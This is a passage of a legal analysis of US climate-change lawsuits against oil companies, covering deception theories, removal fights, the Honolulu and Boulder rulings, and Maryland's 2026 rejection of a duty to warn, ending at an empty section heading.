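Later plaintiffs put more weight on deception. In the Maryland ruling, Justice Booth listed the conduct that each local government blamed for its injuries. Baltimore's 2018 list begins with extracting and refining fossil fuels. Anne Arundel County and Annapolis, which sued in 2021 and amended their complaints in 2024, left extraction off and began with selling the products "while knowing but failing to warn". They also added "public deception campaigns". The change makes sense because companies accused over extraction can reply that the case is really about emissions, the argument that had defeated the earlier plaintiffs. Baltimore also tried to preempt that argument by stating that it did not seek to hold the companies liable for their direct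 emissions or to stop them doing business.

The county and Annapolis also point to the companies' advertising and to their payments to groups that dealt with the government on climate change. In March 2002 Flannery, by then a science strategy manager at Exxon, directly contacted the president's incoming science adviser to pitch the company's views (U.S. Congress hearing record, 2021). The writer of a company document from the same year complained of the UN panel's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. Supran and Oreskes cite the document as an example of Exxon using its research credentials with officials.

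Plaintiffs have a practical reason to argue that the companies misled lawmakers as well as consumers. Few drivers would have given up their cars because of a label on a petrol pump, but governments could have taxed fuel or built railways. The claim that honesty would have reduced emissions is therefore more believable if officials were among those misled.

### The state consumer-protection suits

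Massachusetts took a narrower approach when it sued ExxonMobil in October 2019. The attorney general relied on the state's consumer-protection statute, so she did not have to prove a duty to warn or link any statement to flood damage. The state accuses the company of misleading investors about climate risk and consumers about its products. For example, it alleges that ExxonMobil advertised Synergy petrol and Mobil 1 motor oil as good for the environment without mentioning their contribution to climate change.

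This removes most of the causal chain, but the state can't recover the cost of a sea wall. It can win civil penalties and an order to stop the deceptive marketing. It also needs fairly recent statements, because the time limit for such claims is four years. The advertorials of the 1990s can serve as background, but they are too old to count as violations.

Minnesota combined the two approaches in June 2020, when it sued ExxonMobil, Koch Industries and the API, the organisation through which companies had often spoken together. It brought claims under several consumer-protection statutes, along with claims for fraud and failure to warn, and asked that the defendants pay for a public education campaign on climate change.

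### New York's investor case

New York's investigation led to a trial in 2019 over what ExxonMobil had told investors, not over a failure to warn. The state accused the company of telling investors that it planned for future climate regulation using one set of assumed carbon costs, while often using lower costs, or none, internally. The state dropped its ordinary fraud claims on the last day of the trial. In December, Justice Barry Ostrager rejected the remaining claims, finding no proof of a material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor.

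Ostrager expressly did not treat the ruling as a verdict on the whole "Exxon knew" story, though ExxonMobil's supporters sometimes do. "This is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case," he wrote. The trial concerned how the company accounted for the cost of future regulations, mostly in the 2010s, not whether Exxon or Mobil had misled drivers about the science in the 1990s or owed them a warning. The result does show that a state can suspect much more than it can prove at trial. An earlier attorney general had suggested that the company's accounting of climate risk "may be a sham", but the state could not prove even a misleading disclosure.

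### Knowledge, duty and what the public already knew

Company documents cannot create a duty to warn, however many there are. Gourdine's widow also alleged that the seller knew of the danger, and she lost. The documents do help to prove knowledge, but plaintiffs may not need them even for that. In a state like California, which expects a seller to know what experts know, published climate science could be enough.

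The publications also help the companies argue that the danger was already known. President Johnson's advisers warned of it in 1965, the National Academy of Sciences called for "a lively sense of urgency" in 1977, and Hansen's testimony made headlines in 1988. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did, and a company can use that finding to question what its own warning would have added. Some judges later dismissed suits partly because the public already knew about climate change.

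The plaintiffs answer that the industry paid to keep the public in doubt, and some figures support this. Supran and Oreskes estimate that a typical Exxon paper had tens to hundreds of readers, while millions could see the advertorials, for which Mobil paid about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. This answer supports a claim of deception better than a claim of silence, though. Supran and Oreskes cite one experiment in which reading an ExxonMobil advertorial changed how important people thought an issue was, but nobody has shown how much extra petrol the advertorials sold.

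### Free speech and lobbying

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' rights to speak and to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign in which railroads had secretly used seemingly independent groups to win laws that hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the railroads had not broken antitrust law, even if they had deceived the public, because they were trying to influence legislation. Courts have since applied that principle, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to many other kinds of claim. Advertising that sells a product gets much less protection, and a state may ban it outright if it is misleading.

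Mobil's advertorials had features of both commercial advertising and political speech. They were paid advertisements from an oil company, but they appeared on the opinion page and argued about policy. One from 1997 urged readers not to "rush to a decision at Kyoto", where governments were about to negotiate limits on emissions. Herbert Schmertz, who ran Mobil's public affairs, said in a 1991 interview that influencing the newspaper's editorials was "part of the political campaign", according to The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads*. That remark may be the company's best evidence that the advertorials were political speech, although critics quote it as an admission of manipulation.

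Plaintiffs can partly avoid the problem by suing over what companies told customers and using the lobbying only as evidence of knowledge and motive, which the First Amendment generally allows. But then they may not be able to claim damages for harm that would have been prevented by the laws the lobbying blocked. They would have to show how much extra fuel people burned because the companies misled consumers, which is a smaller and less plausible effect than the lobbying's effect on legislation.

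ExxonMobil raised the petitioning defence early in the Massachusetts case, under the state's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought to punish someone for speaking up, and anti-SLAPP laws let the defendant ask for a quick dismissal. The company argued that the attorney general was suing it over its views on climate policy. In May 2022 the state's highest court ruled that the law does not apply to enforcement suits by the attorney general. The court therefore did not decide whether any of the statements were protected petitioning, and ExxonMobil could still raise the First Amendment later. Because the ruling is based on the attorney general's role as the state's law enforcer, it does not directly help a city or county that sues for its own losses.

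## 2017 to 2026: the fight over the forum, and the cases that went forward

The cities and counties that sued over their own losses first spent years arguing about which court would hear their cases. They filed in state court, and the companies responded with removal, which transfers a case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The plaintiffs then asked for remand, which returns the case to state court.

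### Why both sides cared about the courthouse

The companies stood to gain a lot from removal to federal court, even though state judges must also apply federal law where it overrides their own. Federal standing rules are stricter. A federal judge who kept a climate suit would also probably do so because federal common law governed it, and the Supreme Court had held in *American Electric Power* that the Clean Air Act displaced that law, so removal could end the case.

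As Recktenwald recounts, Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies in a California court under state nuisance law. After the companies removed the litigation to federal court, a judge there ruled that nuisance claims over global warming "must stand or fall under federal common law". The cities added a federal claim to conform to his ruling, and in 2018 he dismissed both claims because the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal one. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in 2020. In *County of San Mateo v. Chevron* (2018), another judge of the same federal trial court had sent a very similar suit back to state court.

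The companies' main obstacle to moving the cases to federal court was the well-pleaded complaint rule. A case arises under federal law only if the plaintiff's own claim does, so a federal defence is not enough, even if the outcome will clearly depend on it. There is an exception for federal statutes that displace state law so completely that any claim on the subject is treated as federal. The Supreme Court has recognised only three such statutes, which cover employee benefits, national banks and labour relations.

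### Baltimore's five years

Baltimore sued in July 2018, and the companies removed the case to federal court on eight theories, according to the law firm Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Delivers Procedural Win to Corporate Defendants in Climate Change*. They also listed eight grounds for removing Honolulu's suit in 2020. They argued that federal common law governed the claims, that the claims raised questions under federal regulations and climate treaties, and that federal statutes preempted them. They pointed to drilling on the outer continental shelf and other federal property, and they invoked admiralty and bankruptcy law. They also relied on a statute that lets federal officers, and people acting under their direction, move cases to federal court. They argued that it applied because they had produced oil and gas under federal direction to support the military and national security.

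A federal trial judge sent Baltimore's case back to state court in 2019. Congress bars most appeals of remand orders, but it makes an exception for cases removed under the federal-officer statute or a similar civil-rights statute. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, read the exception as allowing it to review only the federal-officer ground. It rejected that ground in 2020 and did not consider the other seven.

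The companies asked the Supreme Court to require appeals judges to consider all their arguments for keeping the cases in federal court. They complained in particular that the Fourth Circuit had ignored their argument that federal common law governs interstate air pollution, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Procedural Clarity Provides Win for Industry in Climate Case* (2021) recounts. In *BP p.l.c. v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2021), seven justices agreed that the appeals court had to consider all the arguments. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that Congress had allowed review of the "order" sending a case back to state court, which means the whole order, including the parts about other grounds for federal jurisdiction.

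Baltimore had warned that defendants would add a weak federal-officer argument to every removal just to get an appeal. Gorsuch answered that judges can already penalise frivolous arguments, and that full review might speed up some cases. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, thought the exception would "swallow the rule". Howe (2021) reported in *Court revives federal appeal for oil and gas companies in climate-change case* that Justice Alito, who had disclosed investments in two of the companies, did not take part.

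The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether any of the eight grounds was valid, and in 2022 it again ruled that the case belonged in state court. The court held that federal common law "ceases to exist" once a statute displaces it. It also read the complaint as an attack on the companies' products and "extravagant misinformation campaign", not on emission standards or pollution permits. The Supreme Court refused to hear another appeal in 2023, so the companies' 2021 victory delayed the case by about two years but did not keep it out of state court.

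### What the delay cost

Two other governments went through the same process.

| Plaintiff | Sued in state court | Removal fight ended | State's highest court ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | April 2018 | 2023 | May 2025 |
| Baltimore | July 2018 | 2023 | March 2026 |
| Honolulu | March 2020 | 2023 | October 2023 |

Boulder asked for a jury trial when it filed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Colorado Supreme Court Rules That Boulder’s Tort-Based Climate Change Damages Lawsuit Will* (2025). Seven years later, its lawyers were still arguing about whether the claims could go ahead. The state trial judge had put the case on hold during the federal appeals, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court twice.

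Honolulu's trial judge, Jeffrey Crabtree, ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in March 2022, without waiting for their federal appeal to end. The Climate Litigation Database's *City & County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP* records that Honolulu then persuaded the state's highest court to take the companies' next appeal directly, bypassing the intermediate court. These two steps are a large part of why Honolulu overtook two plaintiffs who had sued almost two years earlier.

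Delay hurts plaintiffs more than defendants in these cases. A city has to repair its roads and drains whether or not anyone has decided who should pay, and each year fewer people are left who can testify about what an oil company's managers believed in 1980. The wait did give the plaintiffs new company documents, including the 1983 Mobil report, and opinions from several federal appeals courts that they could quote in state court. But it also gave the companies a powerful precedent before any state supreme court had considered the question.

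### How New York City was left with no law to sue under

That precedent came from a case with no removal fight, because New York City had chosen to file in federal court. In 2018 it sued Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Exxon Mobil, BP and Shell under New York nuisance and trespass law to make them pay for protecting the city against climate change. The city's programme of more than $20 billion included sea walls, larger drains and public-health measures for heatwaves. The trial judge dismissed the suit within months, and a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal in *City of New York v. Chevron Corp* (2021).

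The city argued that its suit concerned the production, promotion and sale of fuel, and that emissions were only a link in the causal chain. Judge Richard Sullivan considered this "artful pleading". He treated the case as one about global emissions because all the environmental damage the city claimed to its property came from them.

Sullivan then considered which law governed such a case. He compared federal common law to "legal duct tape" that holds until Congress provides something better. It had covered interstate pollution for over a century, he wrote, because those disputes call for a uniform rule and involve the rights of several states at once. He saw greenhouse gases as an extreme example because they mix worldwide, so a company trying to reduce its liability in New York would have to change what it did everywhere.

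The city replied that it was asking for money, not limits on emissions. Sullivan answered that damages also control behaviour. In his reading, the city wanted to impose something like strict liability for burning fossil fuels anywhere in the world, and a company could avoid all liability only by ceasing production. The city had acknowledged in its own brief that damages might lead to "production-side changes".

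After deciding that federal common law governed the suit, Sullivan held that the Clean Air Act had displaced that law for domestic emissions. He agreed with the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Kivalina that displacement applies whether a plaintiff wants an injunction or money. He also reasoned that if nobody can sue an oil company over its own emissions, nobody can sue it over its customers' emissions either.

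Finally, the city argued that state law should apply again once the Act had displaced federal common law. Sullivan disagreed, because federal common law exists only where state law is unsuitable, and Congress had done nothing to make state law more suitable. He wrote that, on the city's theory, Congress could create new state claims just by copying a judge-made federal rule word for word into a statute, even though the federal rule had not changed. A plaintiff could therefore use state law only if the Act authorised it. Relying on *Ouellette*, he thought the Act authorised suits only under the law of the state where the pollution started.

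The Clean Air Act does not regulate foreign emissions, so it had not displaced the federal common law about them. Sullivan still refused to recognise a claim, because penalising those emissions in court might interfere with foreign policy. That left the city with no claim under state law or federal common law.

In Legal Planet's *More NYC Oil* (2021), a lawyer who had represented California in *American Electric Power* criticized the refusal to let state law apply again, calling the opinion "seriously contorted". The lawyer accused the judges of relying on a "general feeling that climate change knows no borders", even though the Clean Air Act expressly preserves state law. Sullivan himself admitted that the precedents on this point were unclear.

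His example of the copied rule is clever but fits the facts badly. In the example, a plaintiff has the same federal claim before and after Congress acts. But the Clean Air Act removed any federal claim New York had for damages, and Congress put nothing in its place. The Act also has two clauses preserving other legal rights, so it is at least a little odd to read that removal as a decision by Congress that flooded cities should have no claim under any law.

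Even so, the companies quickly used the ruling. Michael Burger, a lawyer who had filed a brief in the case for associations of cities, wrote that the decision "has already started to populate briefings in other climate cases" (Burger, in *The Second Circuit Takes on the Clean Air Act’s International Air Pollution*). The companies could argue that it was the first appeals ruling on their actual defence since, as Sullivan pointed out, the courts that had sent cases like Baltimore's back to state court were deciding only where the cases belonged.

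### Honolulu locates the wrong in deception

New York had also accused the companies of playing down the danger, but it conceded that their production and sales were lawful and sought to make them pay for the results. Honolulu based every claim on deception and failure to warn. Crabtree thought this difference made *City of New York* of limited use to the companies. He also remarked that trial judges often see artful pleading, because people keep finding new ways to cause harm and the common law tries to adapt.

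On October 31, 2023, all five judges of Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed that Honolulu's suit could continue. Recktenwald wrote that the source of the alleged injury was the companies' marketing conduct, "not pollution traveling from one state to another", and that emissions were at most a link between that conduct and the flooding. Sullivan had rejected almost the same argument two years earlier, but it works better for Honolulu because the city is suing over marketing that the companies could have stopped while still selling fuel.

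Honolulu also used that distinction to answer the claim that damages would regulate emissions. Its lawyers told the court that the companies could sell as much fuel as they liked without further liability, so long as they began warning people and stopped spreading disinformation. Crabtree had accepted this argument and warned that a "damages = regulation = preemption" doctrine would wipe out much ordinary litigation over drugs and other products. Recktenwald added that a lawsuit does not regulate an activity merely by affecting it. The companies had to identify a federal law that barred the award, and he did not think they had.

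The companies cited *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), in which the Supreme Court treated damages as a form of regulation. That case concerned a railway worker exposed to asbestos, and Recktenwald pointed out that Congress had already taken over the whole field of regulating locomotive equipment. The justices could therefore bar the worker's claims without holding that every large award is a regulation.

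Sullivan had considered federal common law first and the Clean Air Act second. Recktenwald called this order "backwards reasoning", because a court should check that a body of law still exists before asking what it overrides. He thought the companies were arguing that federal common law was both displaced and still in force. He relied on Justice Ginsburg's statement in *American Electric Power* that once the Act displaces federal common law, whether a state suit is available depends, among other things, on whether the Act preempts it.

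He then found nothing in the Act that preempted Honolulu's claims.

- The Act has no clause that expressly bars state tort claims, and one of its clauses preserves rights under "any statute or common law".
- Congress did not take over the whole field of emissions. States write their own plans for meeting federal air standards, and they may usually set stricter limits than the federal ones.
- The claims did not conflict with the Act's purposes. The Act controls pollution and does not deal with how companies market fuel, and a company can obey it while also warning its customers.

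The companies cited *Ouellette*, the Lake Champlain case, in reply. Recktenwald thought it protected polluters from having to meet many states' emissions standards, whereas Honolulu was not asking for any emissions standard. He preferred a 2013 case in which New York City had sued a petrol producer over MTBE, an additive that helped fuel meet the Clean Air Act's requirements but contaminated groundwater. The Second Circuit had let the city's claims stand, including one for failure to warn, because the Act permitted MTBE without requiring it and following the Act did not excuse the producer from its other duties.

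### Why a Hawaii court could hear the case

The companies also argued that Hawaii's courts lacked personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over a particular defendant. Hawaii produces about 0.06 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions each year. The companies said that fuel burned there had therefore not caused Honolulu's injuries, and that its courts could not hold them liable for fuel burned elsewhere.

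Recktenwald relied on *Ford Motor* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they had crashed, although Ford had made and first sold the cars in other states. A claim must "arise out of or relate to" the company's business in the state, and "relate to" does not require that business to have caused the injury. The oil companies had sold and advertised fuel in Hawaii, and Honolulu accused them of misleading buyers there. Recktenwald found this connection even closer than Ford's. He also thought it reasonable to expect corporations with billions in revenue to defend themselves in a state where they did so much business.

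Honolulu could still have trouble later over where the deception took place. Recktenwald described the case as about torts committed and injuries suffered in Hawaii, but misleading Hawaii's drivers cannot have raised the sea measurably. Honolulu's theory is that deception increased fuel use around the world. If a jury may award damages for that, Hawaii law will in effect govern what companies told people in Texas and Germany, which looks more like the problem that worried Sullivan. Damages could be close to nothing if the jury may count only deception in Hawaii. The companies had also objected that the complaint identified no deceptive message made in Hawaii or directed at it, but the court did not need to resolve that objection because their sales and marketing were enough for jurisdiction.

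The U.S. Supreme Court refused to review the ruling in January 2025. In January 2026 the trial court denied summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. The companies failed to obtain a stay, or pause, in May 2026. The case had therefore moved past the stage where judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, but Honolulu still had to prove them.

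### Boulder wins without a failure-to-warn claim

In *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the city and county of Boulder could continue their case against Exxon Mobil and three companies in the Suncor energy group. It was the second state supreme court to let a climate case of this kind continue, according to the City of Boulder's *Colorado Supreme Court Advances Historic Boulder Climate Accountability Case*.

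Boulder pleads public nuisance, private nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy. The trespass claim is for floodwater, fire, hail, rain, snow, wind and invasive species entering its land. The unjust enrichment claim is that the companies kept profits while Boulder bore the costs. Boulder pleads no separate failure-to-warn count, but it alleges that the companies concealed the dangers and misled the public, and its conspiracy claim includes a failure to disclose those dangers. Much of the complaint, however, is about producing and selling fuel "at levels" that change the climate.

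This makes Boulder's case harder to separate from New York's. Honolulu could argue that a company would avoid further liability by warning its customers, but a warning might not satisfy a plaintiff who also objects to the amount of fuel sold. Justice Gabriel, writing for the majority, nevertheless found the Hawaii ruling "substantially on point" and followed its reasoning on preemption. He put more weight on the fact that Boulder was suing fuel producers for damages. The old federal common law dealt with suits to make polluters stop polluting, and he could find no Supreme Court case that applied it to a suit like Boulder's.

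The companies also argued that the suit would interfere with foreign policy. Gabriel asked them for a specific policy that conflicted with Colorado tort law, and they identified none. He thought they were relying instead on a vague federal interest in climate and energy, and he quoted an earlier warning by Supreme Court justices against treating "some brooding federal interest" as a ground for preemption.

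### The Colorado dissent

Justice Samour, joined by Justice Boatright, thought the majority had applied the wrong test. The usual presumption in favour of state law is meant for subjects that states have traditionally governed. Samour wrote that interstate air pollution was never one of those subjects, so ordinary preemption fitted the case poorly. Like Sullivan, he would have asked whether the Clean Air Act authorised the suit, and he found nothing in the Act that did.

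The two sides read the same precedents differently. In *Ouellette*, the Supreme Court had written that the only state suits left were those the Clean Water Act "specifically preserved". Samour took this to mean that state suits needed express authorisation. Gabriel replied that the justices had gone on to analyse preemption at length, which would have been pointless if the lack of such authorisation decided the case. Samour thought Ginsburg's sentence about preemptive effect meant only that the Act, and no longer federal common law, would determine which state claims were available.

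Samour was more persuasive about Boulder's complaint. Boulder had disclaimed any wish to control emissions, but it also complained that the companies "do not plan to stop or substantially reduce" their fossil-fuel activities, and it asked for "remediation and/or abatement" of the hazards by any other practical means. Samour concluded that Boulder wanted to change the companies' conduct by "hitting them where it hurts—their wallets". His point makes it harder to describe the case as only a request for compensation, but it doesn't prove that federal law bars the claims, because most tort suits discourage the conduct they punish.

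He wrote that Boulder might still use Colorado law to recover for emissions from the companies' activities in Colorado, though that would be a very small case. His larger fear was a patchwork of local standards, with dozens of courts trying to work out how much each company had contributed to each local harm. He asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take up the question, and it later agreed. According to Suncor's *Appendix* (2025), the Colorado court had put its ruling on hold on May 27, 2025, two weeks after issuing it, so Boulder's win did not immediately bring a trial closer.

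### What the rulings leave to a trial

The highest courts of Hawaii and Colorado held that federal law does not bar these claims, and Hawaii's also held that its courts have jurisdiction over the out-of-state oil companies. In the Colorado opinion, Justice Gabriel wrote twice that the justices expressed "no opinion" on whether Boulder's claims would succeed. In the Hawaii opinion, Chief Justice Recktenwald left the companies' causation arguments for the merits stage, where Honolulu must prove causation for every claim.

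Honolulu also limited what it can win by saying that it wanted damages only for the climate effects of the companies' deception and failure to warn. It did this to avoid the charge that it was regulating emissions, and Recktenwald relied on the limit. Crabtree presumed, without deciding, that a jury would use the substantial-factor test. That test may help Honolulu show that the companies contributed to its injuries, but it does not determine how much they contributed.

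The parties hardly disputed the duty to warn in either appeal. In Hawaii, the companies' motions to dismiss concerned personal jurisdiction and federal law, so the judges did not have to consider whether a fuel seller owes a warning to everyone climate change might hurt. Crabtree listed duty among the familiar elements of the claims but did not discuss it further. A verdict for Boulder might not settle the question either, because Boulder could win on nuisance or trespass without a jury finding that the companies owed anyone a warning. Maryland's judges did consider the question in 2026 and ruled for the companies.

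## The 2024 to 2026 dismissals, and Maryland's refusal of a duty to warn everyone

Before Maryland's highest court ruled, trial judges in several states had sided with the companies. Most agreed with the Second Circuit that a suit over fuel marketing is really a suit over emissions, which one state's law cannot govern.

In January 2024, Delaware's Superior Court held that the Clean Air Act barred the state from recovering for damage from emissions outside Delaware, but it allowed claims over emissions from sources within the state. That left the state with little to sue for, since Delaware's own emissions cannot have raised the sea measurably. The court also ruled that the consumer-fraud claim was filed too late, because information about climate change had been available to the public for decades.

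In July 2024, Judge Videtta Brown dismissed Baltimore's suit. She relied mainly on federal law, but she also rejected the failure-to-warn claims because they rested on a duty to "warn the world", as Booth recounts. In January 2025 another Maryland judge dismissed the Annapolis and Anne Arundel County suits on the same federal grounds. Trial judges also relied mainly on federal law when they dismissed suits by New Jersey in February, Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in May, and Charleston, South Carolina, in August.

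### New York City and the consumers who already knew

New York City lost for a different reason. In April 2021, weeks after the Second Circuit rejected its claim for the cost of sea walls, the city sued ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and the American Petroleum Institute in state court under its own consumer-protection law. The new suit alleged only deception, accusing the companies of advertising some fuels as cleaner, and themselves as leaders in clean energy, without mentioning what their products do to the climate.

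Justice Anar Patel dismissed the suit in January 2025. The city had argued that the omission mattered to buyers because New Yorkers know about climate change and care about it when they shop. It had also argued that the companies misled them by not saying that fossil fuels cause climate change. Patel wrote that the city "cannot have it both ways", since leaving out a fact does not deceive someone who already knows it. She also concluded that the city's law did not cover the advertisements about clean energy, because they promoted the companies rather than their petrol.

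Patel's conclusion about the omission was well supported, because hardly anyone buying petrol in New York in 2021 needed Exxon to tell them that burning it warms the planet.

Her argument works less well against advertisements that make a product or a company look greener than it is. A driver can know that petrol harms the climate and still be wrong about whether one brand does less harm than another. Drivers who worry about the climate are also the most likely to respond to a green advertisement, so the city's two statements are compatible. The smokers in *Altria* were in a similar position, because the dangers of smoking were well known by then and "light" cigarettes appealed to people who wanted to reduce them.

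What New Yorkers knew in 2021 is weak evidence of what drivers or senators believed in 1990, when the companies' campaign of doubt was beginning. The city could not rely much on this difference, because its suit concerned recent advertising. The earlier period matters more for a government that wants damages for sea walls, and a company that paid to confuse the public then will find it hard to argue that the public already understood the risk. It is also hard for the companies to argue both that the science was too uncertain in 1990 to justify a warning and that the public already knew enough not to need one.

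### How the Maryland justices voted

In Maryland's ruling of March 24, 2026, Booth held that federal law barred all the claims and that, even if it did not, none of them was valid under Maryland law. The ruling did not depend on what the public knew. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland Supreme Court Tosses Climate Suits by Anne Arundel Cities* (2026) reported the vote as 3–2, but seven justices took part. The newspaper may have left out the two who wrote concurring opinions. The opinions show the following division.

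| Justices | Does federal law bar the claims? | Negligent failure to warn | Strict-liability failure to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth, Gould, Eaves, Battaglia | Yes | Fails, no duty | Fails, no duty |
| Fader (chief justice) | Yes | Would not decide | Would not decide |
| Watts | No | Fails | Fails |
| Killough | No | Could proceed if local | Fails, for a different reason |

The vote on federal law was 5–2. Four justices, a bare majority, joined the part on state tort law. One of the four was Lynne Battaglia, who had written *Gourdine* in 2008 and returned as a senior justice to hear this case.

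Chief Justice Fader would have decided only the federal question. He wrote that "the common law is not static" and saw no reason to settle its limits in a case that federal law had already decided. Justice Watts thought that federal law did not bar the claims but that existing Maryland law did not recognise them. She wrote mostly about public nuisance, which she wanted the legislature to deal with, and did not discuss the duty to warn. So five justices thought the negligent-warning claim failed, but only four of them endorsed the reasoning about duty.

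The U.S. Supreme Court had agreed in February to hear Boulder's case, and the companies asked the Maryland justices to wait for the result. The justices refused on March 19, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. BP p.l.c*, and ruled five days later. Booth explained that the Supreme Court might find another state high court's analysis useful, since it differed from Hawaii's and Colorado's. She also thought the Supreme Court might never reach the main question, because it had asked the parties to address whether it had jurisdiction. Killough replied that trying to influence the Supreme Court is not a state court's job.

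The state-law holding may last longer than the federal one. A Supreme Court ruling for Boulder could undo Booth's preemption holding, but the Court cannot decide what duties Maryland tort law imposes. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maryland Shuts Down Climate-Change Litigation* points out that the Court might be unable to review the Maryland decision at all for the same reason.

### The holding on federal law

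Booth closely followed *City of New York*. She did not accept that the suits were only about deception, noting that Baltimore's complaint used the word "emissions" 115 times. She thought even a suit limited to deception would fail, because the alleged lies did their damage by leading people all over the world to burn more fuel, and a large award would regulate conduct far outside Maryland. She then followed Sullivan's reasoning and concluded that the Clean Air Act did not permit these suits under Maryland law. Like him, she also refused to allow a claim over foreign emissions because it might interfere with foreign policy. Transnational Litigation Blog called this "foreign policy handwaving", because the court could not identify a specific doctrine that required it to set state law aside.

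### Three people who were owed nothing

On the duty to warn, Booth restated Maryland's rule that foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty, then relied on three cases in which the court had refused to find one.

In *Valentine v. On Target* (1999), the court held that a gun dealer owed the public no duty to display and sell handguns carefully enough to stop thieves from taking them and shooting people. The judges wrote that no seller owes "a duty to the world at large" to protect it from what other people do, and they described the people at risk as an indeterminate class, "known and unknown".

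*Doe v. Pharmacia & Upjohn* (2005) concerned a laboratory worker who caught HIV while handling the virus at work and then infected his wife. The court held that his employer owed her no duty. This is the harshest of the three rulings, because an employee's wife is not an unknown member of the public.

In *Gourdine* (2008), the judges refused to hold Eli Lilly liable for the death of a motorist in a crash caused by an insulin user, because that would amount to "a duty to the world". Bexis (2008), on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, quotes their remark that Lilly and the victim had had no contact whatsoever. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the judges also thought Lilly could not have expected the driver to ignore her doctor's orders to stop her morning insulin, pass out at the wheel and push another car into an illegally parked lorry.

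Booth applied these cases to climate change in four sentences of an opinion of about 75 pages. She determined that the local governments wanted the companies to have "a duty to warn the entire human race." She wrote that the court had resisted such duties before and that this one would stretch tort law beyond manageable bounds.

### How well the precedents fit

In *Valentine*, a thief had to steal a gun before anyone was hurt, and in *Gourdine*, the judges blamed a patient who had disobeyed her doctor. The oil companies' customers, by contrast, used the fuel as intended when they burned it. If the allegations are true, the companies also had more warning than Lilly did. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore's *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) alleges that the companies accurately predicted severe harm decades ago, particularly to East Coast cities.

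The phrase "duty to warn the entire human race" also does not distinguish the people who would receive a warning from the people it would protect. Baltimore argued that the companies should have put warnings "sufficient to protect bystanders" on their own products, and that the court could require this without recognising a duty to warn the world. For example, a notice on a petrol pump is addressed to drivers, but if it works, it protects a homeowner in Annapolis who never sees it.

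One good reply to this is that the original complaints went further than the brief, and claimed that the companies should have warned the public and public officials as well as consumers. Another is that Gourdine's widow asked only for a better warning to one patient, but lost because of the number of other people that patient might have hurt. In Maryland, then, a court can reject a duty to warn because it would protect too many people, even when the warning itself would go to very few.

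The plaintiffs had a more helpful precedent in *Kiriakos v. Phillips* (2016), in which the same court let a pedestrian sue an adult who had allowed an underage driver to drink at his home. The driver could have hit anyone. According to the Mayor and City Council of Baltimore, courts applying that decision consider whether, in cases of the same general type, the breach and the harm would usually have so little connection that liability should be ruled out. The court also wrote that it requires less connection when the danger is greater. Booth's discussion of duty does not mention the case. She could have distinguished it, because the *Kiriakos* judges relied on a criminal statute against letting minors drink, and Maryland has no comparable statute about warning people of climate change. But *Kiriakos* shows that Maryland sometimes protects strangers nobody could have identified in advance.

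### The other Maryland claims

The local governments' remaining claims failed for similar reasons. The court had never let a government recover damages for a public nuisance, and it had reaffirmed this the day before in Anne Arundel County's suit against Express Scripts. The private nuisance claim failed because Booth thought floods and heat waves affect the whole public alike. That reasoning seems too quick when a city's own roads and buildings are under water.

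Trespass requires a defendant to have some connection with, or control over, whatever enters the plaintiff's land. Maryland had once let a bleach works sue a contractor who had put earth on a building site, after a rainstorm washed the earth into the works' reservoir. Booth thought that treating floodwater the same way would mean finding that the oil companies had some control over all the human activity that warms the planet.

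### Killough's dissent

Justice Killough wrote that the majority had "decided the case Defendants described" instead of the one the plaintiffs brought. In his view, preemption depends on which duty a company allegedly broke, not on the subject of the lawsuit, and the duty here was not to deceive. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the Supreme Court has long treated marketing as a traditional subject of state regulation, so Congress would have to speak clearly to override state law. The Clean Air Act does not mention marketing. Killough relied on *Altria*, in which smokers' fraud claims survived even though Congress had passed a clause about cigarette advertising.

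He had a good answer to Booth's word count. He wrote that a complaint against a tobacco company will use the word "smoke" hundreds of times, and that this does not turn a fraud claim into an attempt to regulate smoke. The word recurs because a plaintiff has to describe how the harm happened.

Killough also objected that the judges were supposed to take Baltimore's allegations as true at this stage, including its statement that it was not suing over the companies' own emissions. If that statement was a pretence, the companies could have tried to prove that with evidence. He added that the Fourth Circuit, which had more freedom to look past how the plaintiffs labelled their claims, had found no hidden federal claim. Booth replied that the federal judges were deciding only whether the case belonged in federal or state court, and had left the ordinary preemption defence for the state courts.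 She is right about that, although the Fourth Circuit also said that Baltimore's claims "do not involve the regulation of emissions".

A month before the ruling, the EPA had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and concluded that the Clean Air Act had never allowed it to regulate them to address climate change. Killough pointed out that Maryland's governments could not sue because federal law covered the subject, while the federal agency in charge said it had no power to act. Challenges to the withdrawal were already in court.

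The dissent's weak point is that it calls the litigation "a fraud case" when no fraud claim remained. Baltimore had not appealed the dismissal of its consumer-protection claim, and its five remaining claims were all for nuisance, trespass or failure to warn. *Altria* let smokers sue for deception, but they could not have sued over missing warnings in advertisements. That limit came from a clause specific to cigarettes, so it does not defeat Killough's argument about the Clean Air Act. Still, it makes *Altria*, his best precedent, a better fit for the dropped consumer-protection claim than for the five that remained.

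### A local duty to warn

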